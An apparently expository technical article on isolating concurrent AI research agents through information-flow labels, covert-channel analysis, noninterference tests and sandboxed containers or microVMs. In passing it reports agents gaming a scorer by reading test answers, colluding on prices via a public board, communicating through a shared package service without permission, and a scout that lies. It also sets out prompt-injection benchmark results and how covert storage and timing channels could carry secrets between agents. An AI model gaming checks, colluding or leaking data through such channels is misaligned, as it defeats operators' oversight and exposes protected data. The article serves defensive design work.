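# Compartmentalizing concurrent AI research agents through information-flow control

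## What concurrent research agents share, and why one would limit it

Compartmentalization in computing means dividing programs and data into groups, with free sharing within each group and rules for sharing between groups. Operating-system designers worked out much of the theory between the early 1970s and the 1990s, for machines where many users ran programs they could not fully trust. The theory now also applies to clusters where many AI agents do research at the same time, reading from the same disks and installing software from the same server. Information-flow control is the branch of this theory that restricts where information may go after a program has read it.

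A research agent is a language model that runs code and tools over many steps to do research. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works as a loop. The model plans a step, the software around it (the harness) turns the plan into an action, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. A run is one agent's execution on one task, from launch to shutdown. Because every outcome feeds the next plan, whatever a run reads can affect anything it writes afterwards.

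In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak model as its teacher. Each copy had its own sandbox, an isolated place to run code. By design, all nine shared a forum for findings, a store for code and a remote server that scored their ideas. On a scale where 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 means it reaches its full potential, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 agent-hours, for about $18,000. However, their best method gave no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Because the comparison is with people, it does not show how much the forum contributed, though it is easy to see why one would want agents to share their work.

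### Twelve agents and five services

Suppose, as an example, that one organisation owns a cluster and every agent on it, and can change any setting anywhere. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance. The cluster has twelve agents, divided into four compartments of three. A compartment is a group of runs and data within which sharing is unrestricted, while rules limit sharing with anything outside it.

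| Compartment | Agents | Work |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1, A2, A3 | Replicates an experiment |
| B | B1, B2, B3 | Replicates the same experiment, independently of A |
| D | D1, D2, D3 | Analyses a restricted dataset, say patient records under licence |
| G | G1, G2, G3 | Holds the held-out answers (test answers that nobody else may see) and scores results |

All twelve use five services:

- The file store keeps code, data and trained models on common disks.
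- The package mirror is an internal server that stores copies of public software packages for runs without internet access.
- The job scheduler takes requests for processor time and decides which job starts when.
- The model server runs the language model itself and answers every agent's requests to it.
- The results log records experiments and scores for others to read.

Only the results log is meant to tell one agent what another has found, but the other four hold queues, caches, files or counters that one run can change and another can detect. FINOS's *Multi-Agent Isolation and Segmentation*, guidance for financial firms, covers the machine an agent runs on, its stored state and memory, its messages, and the databases, caches and outside services that several agents share. Giving each of twelve agents its own virtual machine would address only the first of these.

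### Who may read, and where the information goes next

Access control determines who may read a file. Suppose the operator lets D's agents read the patient table and denies it to the other nine. D1 reads the table, fits a model, and writes a note to the results log that mentions one unusual patient's age and diagnosis. A2 reads the log. The patient's details have now left D, even though D1 was allowed to read the table and write to the log, and A2 was allowed to read the log.

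Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of work, that an operator who protects a secret with access control alone must grant access only to programs that will not pass the secret on. Access control cannot identify those programs. Information-flow control instead attaches the rule to the information itself. The patient table carries a label, a tag naming the compartments whose information it may contain, and the label follows the data into D1's run and then into D1's note. The log then rejects the note, or holds it until someone approves its release (declassification).

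*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) brings this to language-model agents. It argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats an arbitrary program, and enforce the policy outside the model. The policy then applies whether a forbidden action comes from an attacker's text, an error or a misaligned goal, so stopping the note doesn't require knowing why D1 wrote the patient's age into the log. The paper concedes that language models mix all their inputs, and that working out which source a given output came from is an open research problem. A cautious operator therefore has to assume that anything D1 writes after reading the table may contain some of the table.

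The same controls also protect integrity, which means keeping out information from the wrong sources. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Kenneth Biba with observing that this mirrors confidentiality, which keeps information from reaching the wrong destinations. G needs both, because its answers must not get out and nothing that A or B submits should be able to alter how G scores.

The strictest standard for either kind is noninterference, which means that nothing done in one compartment changes what another can observe. One tests for it by comparing two executions that differ only in the secret input, and there is a channel if an outsider can see any difference between them.

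### Permitted, storage and timing channels

The study of such channels goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973). Lampson imagined a customer who gives data to a service program that somebody else owns. If the service computes the wrong answer, the customer at least has that answer as evidence, but if it secretly passes the data to its owner, there will generally be no sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and listed the ways he could think of for the data to leak. The service might keep the data until its owner calls it, write the data to a permanent or temporary file, or send a message. It might also encode the data in the bill, in the locks on files, or in the load it puts on the machine.

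He sorted these into storage, "legitimate" channels such as the bill, and "covert" channels such as the load. The vocabulary has shifted since. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, notes that specialists came to call both storage and timing channels covert. The plainest terms are these:

- A permitted channel is a path that the policy allows, such as the results log. It can still carry more than anyone intended, as Lampson's bill does.
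- A storage channel is an unintended path in which one run changes stored state that another can read.
- A timing channel is an unintended path in which one run affects how long another's operations take.

According to the National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), there is no fundamental theoretical difference between the last two, and a change in how sender and receiver synchronise can turn one into the other. The distinction is still useful in practice because the remedies differ.

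File locks can act as a storage channel. Some systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it. One program can therefore send a bit just by opening the file to read or leaving it closed, and another can check whether the file is open. So read-only access to the file store does not by itself stop any of the twelve agents from sending information. Lampson's remedy was to give the reader a private copy as soon as another program wants to write, so that the writer can't tell anyone is reading.

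Timing channels are harder to close. A run that alternates between heavy computing and heavy disk use slows its neighbours in a pattern they can measure. Other jobs blur the pattern, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can still get information through as long as the effect is not zero. Total isolation would prevent these leaks, but he rejected it as impractical because a confined program could not even call the operating system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers can close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the remaining covert channels seems to carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

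Lampson's less demanding alternative was to tolerate some leakage and bound the channel's capacity, the most information it can carry reliably per second or per message. Smaller secrets need tighter bounds. If G's answer key covers 500 questions with four options each, it contains 1,000 bits, and a channel of one bit per second can leak it in under 17 minutes. A one-gigabyte dataset in D would take about 250 years at that rate, but a single patient's record would not take long.

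Millen lists what an attacker needed in the older setting: a planted program that finds the data, encodes it and leaks it slowly, and a cooperating receiver that runs at the same time, all without tripping an alarm. Several of these conditions hold from the start on a research cluster, where agents write and run code as their ordinary work and many run at once, so a leak may take less effort to arrange. The sender and receiver also need a common convention, and copies of one model may need less prior agreement than unrelated agents would. In an early version of a game-building experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave a branch of their code the same name. The agents were not communicating covertly, but the result suggests that identical agents could choose the same file name or the same place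 to look without exchanging a message.

### Four reasons for a boundary

The most familiar reason to limit sharing is to contain restricted data, and D1's note about the patient is an example of containment failing. The reason applies equally to G's answers, since agents working to raise a score tend to use whatever raises it. In the nine-agent study, one agent had to predict whether pieces of code were correct, and it found that it could run the code against tests and read off the answers. Anthropic caught and disqualified the entry, and concluded that automated researchers need evaluations they cannot tamper with.

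A and B are kept apart for a different reason. Agreement between two replications is useful evidence only if neither copied the other. Suppose each has a 10% chance of reaching the wrong verdict on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. With error rate *p* and correlation ρ between the errors, the chance that both are wrong is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*), which is 5.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 10% if B adopts A's result. Discussion can also lead a group to overlook evidence that only one member holds. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and split the decisive facts among them. Groups of its Mythos 5 model voted for the right option about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

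However, separation alone does not make A and B independent. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by following light) or a self-hosting compiler, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. The nine alignment researchers also quickly settled on similar ideas when they all started from the same prompt. Two replications by the same model share many of their errors even if neither has read the other's work, so A and B probably need different prompts, and ideally different models, as well as a boundary.

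Errors and bad instructions also spread. A mistaken note in the log, such as one saying that a data-cleaning script is safe to skip, can reach eleven other runs before anyone checks the script. Agents vary in how well they catch such errors. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle detect the lies, but nobody warned it that a source might be unreliable. As the lying increased, routing accuracy stayed near 0.85 for Mythos 5 and fell to 0.62 for the Sonnet models. Outside tests, agents in a 2026 incident exchanged information through a shared package service without permission to communicate, and did not consistently distrust goals that came from their peers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

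The remaining reason is to limit coordinated action, where each agent's conduct looks acceptable but the joint result does not. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, each tasked with maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private back-channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings board. A results log is also a public board, so if D's agents can see which claims the scorers in G let through, they could converge on a way of padding their reports without any of them proposing it.

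These reasons call for different boundaries, and a single wall around each compartment serves none of them especially well. The National Computer Security Center distinguishes a policy that forbids all flow between two parties from one that allows flow in one direction, and notes that the same path can be a covert channel under the first and an authorised one under the second. A and B need all flow between them forbidden, but only until both have submitted. That includes indirect flow. If G publishes a common leaderboard, B can learn from A's scores which approaches worked. The one-way policy suits D, because papers, code and public data can flow in without endangering the patients, and only what comes out needs approval.

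To stop errors from spreading, the operator has to control what information comes in, especially into G, which might accept predictions only as numbers, with no free text. Checking the content of messages does little to prevent coordination, because agents can coordinate through messages that contain nothing objectionable, such as a list of prices. The operator has to limit what agents can see of one another's conduct and how soon they see it.

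Cutting agents off from each other can also cause harm. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded it with automatic requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. Agents that could communicate might have agreed on a protocol, and Anthropic suggests giving them a central forum to do so. On a cluster where A and B are not allowed to communicate, the operator has to set the scheduler's limits for them.

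## Labels that record what each agent has seen

For D's label to follow the patient data into D1's note, the system needs rules for comparing and combining labels. Nearly all label-tracking systems build on a model the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in 1976.

### Denning's lattice

In Denning's model, every piece of data has a security class, and information may flow from one class to another only if the ordering of the classes permits it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) restates this for language-model agents in four parts: a finite set of labels, an order that defines the permitted flows, a function that assigns each item a label, and a check that compares the source's label with the destination's before any transfer.

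The order also has to cover results that combine sources with different labels. A result drawn from a public paper and a secret table must be at least as restricted as the table. In a lattice, any two labels have a join, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. The system labels anything derived from two sources with the join of their labels.

The usual ways of ordering labels come from two 1970s models. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula's 1973 model ranks data by secrecy. A program may read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it, so a program working at the secret level can't write to a public file, by accident or on purpose. Biba's integrity model reverses these rules. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, summarise it as a rule that less trustworthy data should not influence actions that need more trustworthy inputs.

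The four compartments on the cluster have no ranking, since A's work is neither more nor less secret than B's, so each label is a set of compartments. Four compartments give 2⁴ = 16 possible labels, from the empty set ∅ for public material up to {A, B, D, G}. Information may flow from one label to another only if the first is a subset of the second, and the join of two labels is their union. Neither {A} nor {B} is a subset of the other, so nothing may flow between A and B.

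Some systems express the same idea in reverse, by labeling each document with the people who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, so the join of two labels is the intersection of their lists of readers. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both.

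With sets of compartments, an operator needs two rules. Let L be a run's label.

- **Reading.** When the run reads an object o, L becomes L ∪ label(o).
- **Writing.** The run may write to a destination only if L is a subset of what that destination may hold. Whatever it writes there gets the label L.

Together, these rules ensure that each item's label lists every compartment whose information could have reached it through reads and writes that the system can observe, however many runs and files the information passed through.

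### An agent in A reads D's data

Suppose A1 wants to know whether the effect it is replicating also appears in patients, and the operator lets it read D's table.

| What A1 does | A1's label afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with A's task and code | {A} | |
| Reads a public paper, labelled ∅ | {A} | Allowed |
| Writes to A's repository, which may hold {A} | {A} | Allowed |
| Reads the patient table, labelled {D} | {A, D} | Allowed |
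| Writes to A's repository again | {A, D} | Refused, because {A, D} is not a subset of {A} |
| Writes to a joint folder, which may hold {A, D} | {A, D} | Allowed |

The refusal applies to everything A1 might write, even a corrected typo in A's documentation, because the system cannot detect whether something in the table influenced which typo A1 chose to correct. The operator could restart A1 from a copy saved before it read the table. This would return its label to {A}, but A1 would lose everything it had learned since that copy was saved.

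A1 probably needs to take only one result back to A, such as an average effect of 0.31 across 4,200 patients. It writes this result as a sentence in the joint folder, with the label {A, D}. A reviewer for D reads the sentence and approves its release, and the system makes a copy labelled {A}. The copy can go into A's repository, where A2 and A3 can read it without acquiring D's label. A1 itself stays at {A, D} because it still has the patient table in its context (the text the model works from).

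The approval must come from whoever is responsible for D's data, because the reviewer is removing D from the label. A's team can't give it, since they benefit from the release, and neither can A1. If the same sentence went to B, whoever is responsible for A's data would also have to approve. In general, a release needs approval from those responsible for each compartment that is in the item's label but that the destination isn't allowed to hold.

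A may also want a say in what enters its own repository. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* distinguishes declassification from endorsement, which lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. Approval for one need not imply approval for the other. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved for their small programming language for agents that relaxing integrity leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact, and that relaxing confidentiality leaves the integrity guarantee intact.

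Recent designs keep approvals narrow. In *APPA* (2026), an approval covers one action and then expires, and a sub-task's approval doesn't carry over to the task that started it. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a model's explanation can point to evidence but can never remove a label. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let people endorse incoming data but deliberately left out a matching button for releasing secrets. They argue that whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation, so they ask for approval of each action instead. For A1, this means that D's reviewer approves one sentence without giving A1 standing permission to write summaries.

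The reviewer also has to consider how much hidden information a summary could carry. Three four-digit numbers can carry up to 40 bits, and 12 or 13 bits are enough to single out one patient among 4,200. The risk is smaller if D's own approved code computes the average, because A1 then doesn't choose the digits. Costa and colleagues use labels that rank outputs by how much information they can carry, from a yes-or-no answer to a choice from a fixed list to free text. A policy can then release a yes-or-no answer automatically and hold back a paragraph.

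Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, automated part of the review for personal assistants. Their system, FlowSeal, intercepts every write and every share outside the assistant's context. When a check depends on meaning, a separate model call compares the proposed text with the protected records without seeing the conversation. Across eight kinds of attack, between 0% and 3.3% of the protected items leaked. The assistant completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, against 75.9% with the best of the prompt-based defences. A 3% leak is still a lot for patient records, and convenience is a poor reason to accept it, so a check like this works better as a step before D's reviewer than as a replacement.

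### Why labels accumulate

Under the reading rule, a run's label can grow but never shrink. Suppose that 2% of the items in a shared folder carry D's label and a run opens 100 items at random. The chance that it avoids D's label is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If it opens even one item with D's label, its output carries that label too, which raises the share of such items for everyone who reads the folder later. Security researchers call this label creep. If nothing is done about it, most runs end up with the label {A, B, D, G} and can't write anywhere useful.

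This problem is worse with language models, because an analyst can often show that one output of an ordinary program doesn't depend on one input, but nobody can yet do that reliably for a model. Costa and colleagues therefore label every response with the join of the labels of everything in the context, which they call sound but possibly too conservative. They cite a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds which messages influenced a response and then generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response can have a less restrictive label because the other messages were not in the model's context.

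*AgentKernel* (2026) describes the same choice for an agent's memory. One label for a whole session is safe, but according to the paper it soon becomes too restrictive to be practical for interactive agents. Separate labels for each remembered item are far more usable, but they are correct only if the system identifies every source of each item, and text written to obscure its origins can make the system miss one. For D's records, where a missed label would disclose a patient's information, the session label seems the better default, and the operator can look for ways to keep sessions short.

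Sub-agents are one such way. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, which keeps a running label on each computation, as the reading rule does, but lets an agent start a sub-agent whose label rises separately. If A1 has a sub-agent read the patient table, the sub-agent ends at {A, D} and returns a sealed result. A1 can pass this result to any destination that may hold {A, D}, and stays at {A} unless it opens the result.

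### Keeping data out of the planner's context

The sealed result is a version of the dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The pattern came out of work on prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or a web page and an agent obeys them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a privileged model that decides what to do and a quarantined model that processes the untrusted data. The quarantined model has no tools, so a hidden instruction can corrupt its answer but can't start an action.

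CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), turns the pattern into a program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, the privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. When the plan needs information from an email, the quarantined model extracts it, and the interpreter stores the value with a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy allows or denies the call based on those records. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a version for groups of agents that sends trusted instructions and tool-derived data through separate channels, so the data never enters the receiving planner's instructions.

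FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner respond to what it finds. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the planner's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and schedule a meeting if one of them requests it:

1. The planner fetches the emails and receives a variable name in place of their text.
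2. It asks a quarantined model whether the emails request a meeting, and limits the answer to yes or no.
3. It looks at the answer, which exposes it to one bit of untrusted information.
4. If the answer is yes, it has the quarantined model extract the date and the participants into a second variable.
5. It passes that variable's name to the calendar tool, and FIDES fills in the contents after checking the labels.

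The planner can also open a variable in full, but its context then takes on the variable's label, which limits what the planner may do next. Microsoft (2026) has since shipped FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework.

This kind of hiding works best when the agent can choose its actions without seeing the data. Costa and colleagues classified the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office work, and found that the right actions depended on the data in 5% of the workspace tasks, 10% of the travel tasks and over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. The share is probably even higher in research, since the result of one experiment usually determines the next. A planner that never sees the results can run a fixed series of measurements, but it would struggle to work out why one failed.

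### What the tests found

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, and 36 injection tasks in which planted text is meant to make the agent do something else. Costa and colleagues paired each user task with every injection task in the same setting, used GPT-4o as the model, and averaged five runs. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With checks, none succeeded against either agent.

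However, the checks blocked a lot of legitimate work. The table shows task completion with the checks off and on. The figures for the ordinary agent and FIDES are unweighted averages over the four settings, measured without an attack.

| Agent and test | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, AgentDojo (Costa and colleagues) | 84% | 42% |
| FIDES, AgentDojo (Costa and colleagues) | 61% | 50% |
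| SPA, AgentDojo (Girrens and Wang) | 53% | 29% |
| SPA, tasks spread over several requests (Girrens and Wang) | 63% | 35% |
| ELBA, Slack tasks under a worst-case attack (Zhou and colleagues) | 67–76% | 40–48% |

FIDES's completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of an ordinary agent under the same checks, or 16 points higher with the stronger model o1. It was far lower than that of an agent under no checks. SPA fixes its whole plan before any tool runs, and stores results with their labels so that later requests can use them without showing their contents to the planner. SPA's completion rate fell mainly because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside data, which the integrity rule forbids. Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in their own language on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its checks always on, this agent completed about as many tasks as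 CaMeL did with checks off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Turning on CaMeL's checks halved its completion rate.

Kolluri and colleagues object that these comparisons make the unprotected agent look better than it is, because in practice a person has to approve its risky actions. They measured how many tasks an agent could finish without any approval. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks this way, FIDES 50.1%, and their own system, Prudentia, 59.1%. Prudentia shows the planner the labels and policies, so it can avoid actions that would need approval. It can also ask a person to endorse an email containing ten errands, instead of asking for approval ten times. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the successful tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks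 (73.2% compared with 75.7%). No people took part in the test; the researchers counted actions that failed the policy check and assumed that somebody would have approved them.

Zhou and colleagues ran Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5 on the Slack tasks without policies, and every model resisted all 105 standard attacks. The standard attacks therefore can't show whether policies protect these newer models. Zhou and colleagues then altered ELBA so that any sub-agent that read an injected instruction received it as its whole task. Between 16% and 42% of the altered attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, but all 735 attempts on each model failed with policies in place. This test is the most informative for a research cluster because it measures whether the labels still stop attacks when an agent is working against the operator.

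The tests provide much less evidence about protecting secrets. In their AgentDojo runs, Costa and colleagues hid data from the planner only because it was untrusted, not because it was confidential. D's patient table is trustworthy but secret, so the runs didn't test hiding data like it.

### When the agent itself may pass information on

All of these systems are designed for an adversary who writes a malicious email and an agent that is loyal but might be fooled. Costa et al. and Kolluri et al. fully trust the planner's model. Shim et al. assume that the agent would not leak on purpose, and Girrens and Wang exclude alignment failures. On the cluster, however, an agent might pass on information to raise a score or because another agent asked for it.

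Some of the protection remains after this change. If the check runs outside the model, A1 with the label {A, D} can't write to A's repository, whatever its reasons. But one common exception becomes dangerous. Kolluri and colleagues let an agent send data out if the recipients may read it, or if the agent made the decision with only trusted material in its context. The rationale is that without untrusted text to mislead the agent, the release must be what the user wanted. If D1 has read only D's trusted table, the exception would let it send that table anywhere. An operator who doesn't trust the agents has to remove the exception and check the recipient every time.

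A bigger problem is that FIDES and CaMeL check labels only when the agent calls a tool. A research agent's main tool runs code, and a script can open files, start other programs and use the network without another tool call. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that tool-level checks miss all of these actions. Asking a model to watch for them is not enough either. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) observes that if a model correctly refuses forbidden access 99% of the time, an attacker can still exploit the remaining 1%.

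Operating-system researchers faced the same problem with ordinary programs they couldn't trust, and put the labels on whole processes (running programs together with their memory). Asbestos (2005) and HiStar (2006) were new operating systems built around these labels, and Flume (2007) brought them to Linux. Each system compares labels whenever a process sends a message or reads or writes a file, without analyzing what the program is doing. In A1's case, a single label would cover the model's harness, every script the model writes and every program those scripts start, which is coarse but means the label's accuracy no longer depends on the model.

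ActPlane does something similar for present-day agents from inside the Linux kernel. It attaches labels to processes, files and network connections, and passes them on as programs interact. The operator loads the main rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add restrictions but can't weaken the operator's. Zheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.9% on agent workloads and up to 8.4% when compiling a kernel. On their benchmark, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many policy violations as the alternatives, including FIDES. It doesn't inspect the contents of files or cover side channels such as timing.

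Another design question is when a process's label should change. If a run's label rises automatically whenever a message arrives, outsiders can tell whether the run received something secret by checking whether it can still write to a public place. HiStar and Flume avoid this by changing a process's label only when the process itself asks. On the cluster, the operator could go further and fix each run's label at launch. A1 would start either at {A}, with no access to the patient table, or at {A, D}, with no way to write to A's repository.

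The reading rule also causes a problem for shared services. The model server reads prompts from all twelve agents, so it would soon have the label {A, B, D, G} and could not answer any of them. The operator has to either give each compartment its own server or trust one server to keep the requests apart. Asbestos supported the second option by letting one server process hold each user's data in a separately labelled part of its memory, but this approach still depends on the server's code being correct.

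### Noninterference and the two-run test

Labels are a means of enforcement, and an operator needs some way to find out whether they worked. The standard is noninterference, which Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of security*, credits to Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer. Agents behave randomly, so B may see something different each time even if A does nothing, and the definition has to compare probabilities. Let s be a secret in A, x the inputs to B, and O everything B observes. Noninterference holds if, for every x and every pair of secrets s₀ and s₁,

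P(O | s₀, x) = P(O | s₁, x).

FIDES provides a weaker guarantee called explicit secrecy, which prevents secret data from being copied to the wrong place but ignores what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. If an agent opens the calendar only when a confidential email asks for a meeting, anyone who can see the calendar being opened learns something about the email. Costa and colleagues considered full noninterference too restrictive because it would forbid nearly every publicly visible write after any read of a secret. The two rules restricted A1 in this way when they blocked its typo correction. An operator can accept the restriction for runs that handle D's table and use the weaker guarantee where a leak would matter less.

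Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for every program in their language, including agents that write and run code, and checked the proof by computer. This property allows for randomness but ignores what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. They also found flaws in CaMeL's tracking, which could miss information that a program reveals by *not* taking a step and didn't extend to an ordinary retry loop around the tracked code. Such guarantees hold only where information is tracked. Barthe describes unwinding, which reduces a proof about a whole system to simpler claims about single steps, but a cluster with a package mirror and a scheduler is too large and changes too often for anyone to prove much about all of it.

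It is possible to test it, however:

1. Choose two versions of a secret in A, such as a positive and a negative result for the replication.
2. Reset the cluster to the same starting state and run it with one version, keeping B's task, files and random seeds fixed.
3. Record everything that reaches B, including error messages, file listings, refused requests and the order in which jobs finish.
4. Reset it and repeat with the other version.
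5. Do this many times, in random order, and compare the two distributions.

One measure of the difference is the total variation distance, δ = ½ Σ |P(o | s₀, x) − P(o | s₁, x)|, summed over every observation o that B might make. If the two secrets are equally likely, an observer who sees one run can guess correctly which was in place with probability at most ½ + δ/2. With a δ of 0.1, the best guess is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

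Small differences take many runs to find. If B sees a certain error in 10% of runs with one secret and 15% with the other, the test needs about 680 runs with each secret to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Using a full agent as B would be expensive and add a lot of noise. A fixed script that makes the same requests every time and logs the answers is cheaper, and any difference it records comes from the cluster. The operator should still run some tests with real agents, because they will look in places the script's author didn't think of.

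A summary that D's reviewer has released is supposed to change what A sees, so a test for other leaks from D to A should hold that summary constant. The operator can use two patient tables that differ in their individual records but produce the same approved average. If A's observations still differ, something other than the summary is getting out. Any such test can only expose leaks of information that differs between its two runs. Two tables of equal size won't expose a leak through disk usage, and two equally busy runs won't expose one through the job queue, so the operator should also compare a large dataset with a small one, and a busy compartment with an idle one.

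## Separate filesystems and execution environments

Labels control only the information flows that the system tracks. An operator can block many others by giving each run its own files, processes and temporary storage, and removing them when the run ends. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the usual method is to start a new container from a known image for each task and destroy it afterward. A container is a group of processes with its own view of the files, the process list and the network. An image is the fixed set of files that a container starts from.

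### One run from launch to deletion

DeepSeek starts about three million such environments a day on one unit of its cluster, mostly to train and test agents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform works, and the same steps would suit A1.

A1's launch request specifies an image, limits on memory and processor time, a maximum lifetime, and the network services A1 may reach. DSec then builds the filesystem in layers. The bottom layer is a base image with the operating system and, say, Python. The task's code and the agent's tools sit above it as separate read-only layers, and an empty layer that belongs only to A1 goes on top. The layers look like one ordinary directory tree to A1, but everything it writes goes into the top layer.

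This is copy-on-write storage. When A1 opens a file, the system looks in the private layer first and then in the layers below. The first time A1 changes a shared file, the system copies it into the private layer and changes the copy. If A1 deletes a shared file, the system puts a marker in the private layer that hides the original. Even a run with no reason to change its software needs this layer, because some tools write into their own installation folders. Python, for example, does this when it saves compiled code. Huang and colleagues note that strictly read-only folders conflict with this behavior.

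A1 gets datasets through read-only mounts, which attach an existing directory to A1's directory tree without copying it. The operator should mount only what A1's label allows. The patient table is then missing from A1's tree, so no permission setting has to protect it there.

Programs also leave partial downloads, unpacked archives and crash reports in temporary directories. FINOS recommends separate temporary storage and caches for each type of agent. On this cluster each run needs its own, because A1 and B1 are the same type of agent but must not share them.

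A1 needs a credential to identify itself to services such as the results log. If many runs use the same one, a service can't identify which run wrote what, so it can't apply the runs' labels. *Tracekit Box* (2026) keeps the real credential out of the environment. The agent holds only a placeholder, and a proxy on the host machine inserts the real value into requests to approved addresses and removes it from responses. A1 can use such a credential but can't leave it in a file for another run to find.

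When A1 finishes, its results have to leave the private layer. Copying out the whole layer would also export scratch files and anything hidden in them, so *Tracekit Box* decides whether to export each file. *Sandlock* (2026), which confines individual processes, is designed to let the operator preview a run's file changes and then commit or discard them. A1's export might be one table of scores and some code, both with A1's label. The operator then deletes everything else. DSec does this deletion automatically when a run reaches its maximum lifetime, so abandoned runs don't stay on the machine.

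### Directories, containers and small virtual machines

The simplest separation gives each agent its own user account and a directory that other accounts can't open. All the agents still use one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices. On an ordinary Linux machine they also share a process list, a temporary directory and a network address. B1 can't read A1's files, but it can usually see the programs A1 has started and their settings, which may be enough to spoil an independent replication.

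Containers hide the process list and other agents' files, but they share the kernel, so a kernel bug can affect every container on the machine. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) examines seven vulnerabilities from 2022 to 2024 that let programs escape from containers. Agents can also trigger kernel bugs by accident. One DSec agent ran a text search across its whole filesystem, and reading a kernel status file during the search triggered a bug that crashed the kernel.

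A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a crash like this stops only what is running inside that machine. A microVM is a small virtual machine that leaves out most of the hardware a full one imitates. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) presents Amazon's version, which is the basis of both *Tracekit Box* and DSec's microVMs. MicroVMs on the same host still share its processor, storage device and hypervisor (the software that runs them), and information can leak through the processor. OpenAI used a separate container for each run before the 2026 incident and now requires virtual machines for high-risk code.

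gVisor is an intermediate option. It runs a second kernel as an ordinary program between a container and the host kernel, so the container's requests don't reach the host kernel directly.

Published start-up times vary mainly because researchers time different things. *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (Jain, 2020) gives Firecracker's advertised time as 125 milliseconds, which covers booting up to the application's code. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) measured 700 to 1,300 milliseconds inside production container frameworks, which have more to set up. *Nanvix* (2026) timed a small web server from the first request to its response, while Moore and Zenla timed the full start of a container whose image was already on the machine. Both teams built systems that compete with Firecracker.

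| | Separate directories | Containers | MicroVMs (Firecracker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each run has its own | Account and files | View of files, processes and network | Kernel, memory and virtual disk |
| Runs still share | Kernel, process list, network address, host, storage device | Kernel, host, storage device | Host, hypervisor, storage device |
| Start-up, *Nanvix* | 3 ms (a plain process) | 161 ms (gVisor) | 1,055 ms, or 69 ms from a saved snapshot |
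| Start-up, Moore and Zenla | | 0.57 s (Docker), 0.68 s (gVisor) | 2.4 s |
| Runs that one DSec machine has held | | 3,200 | 800 |

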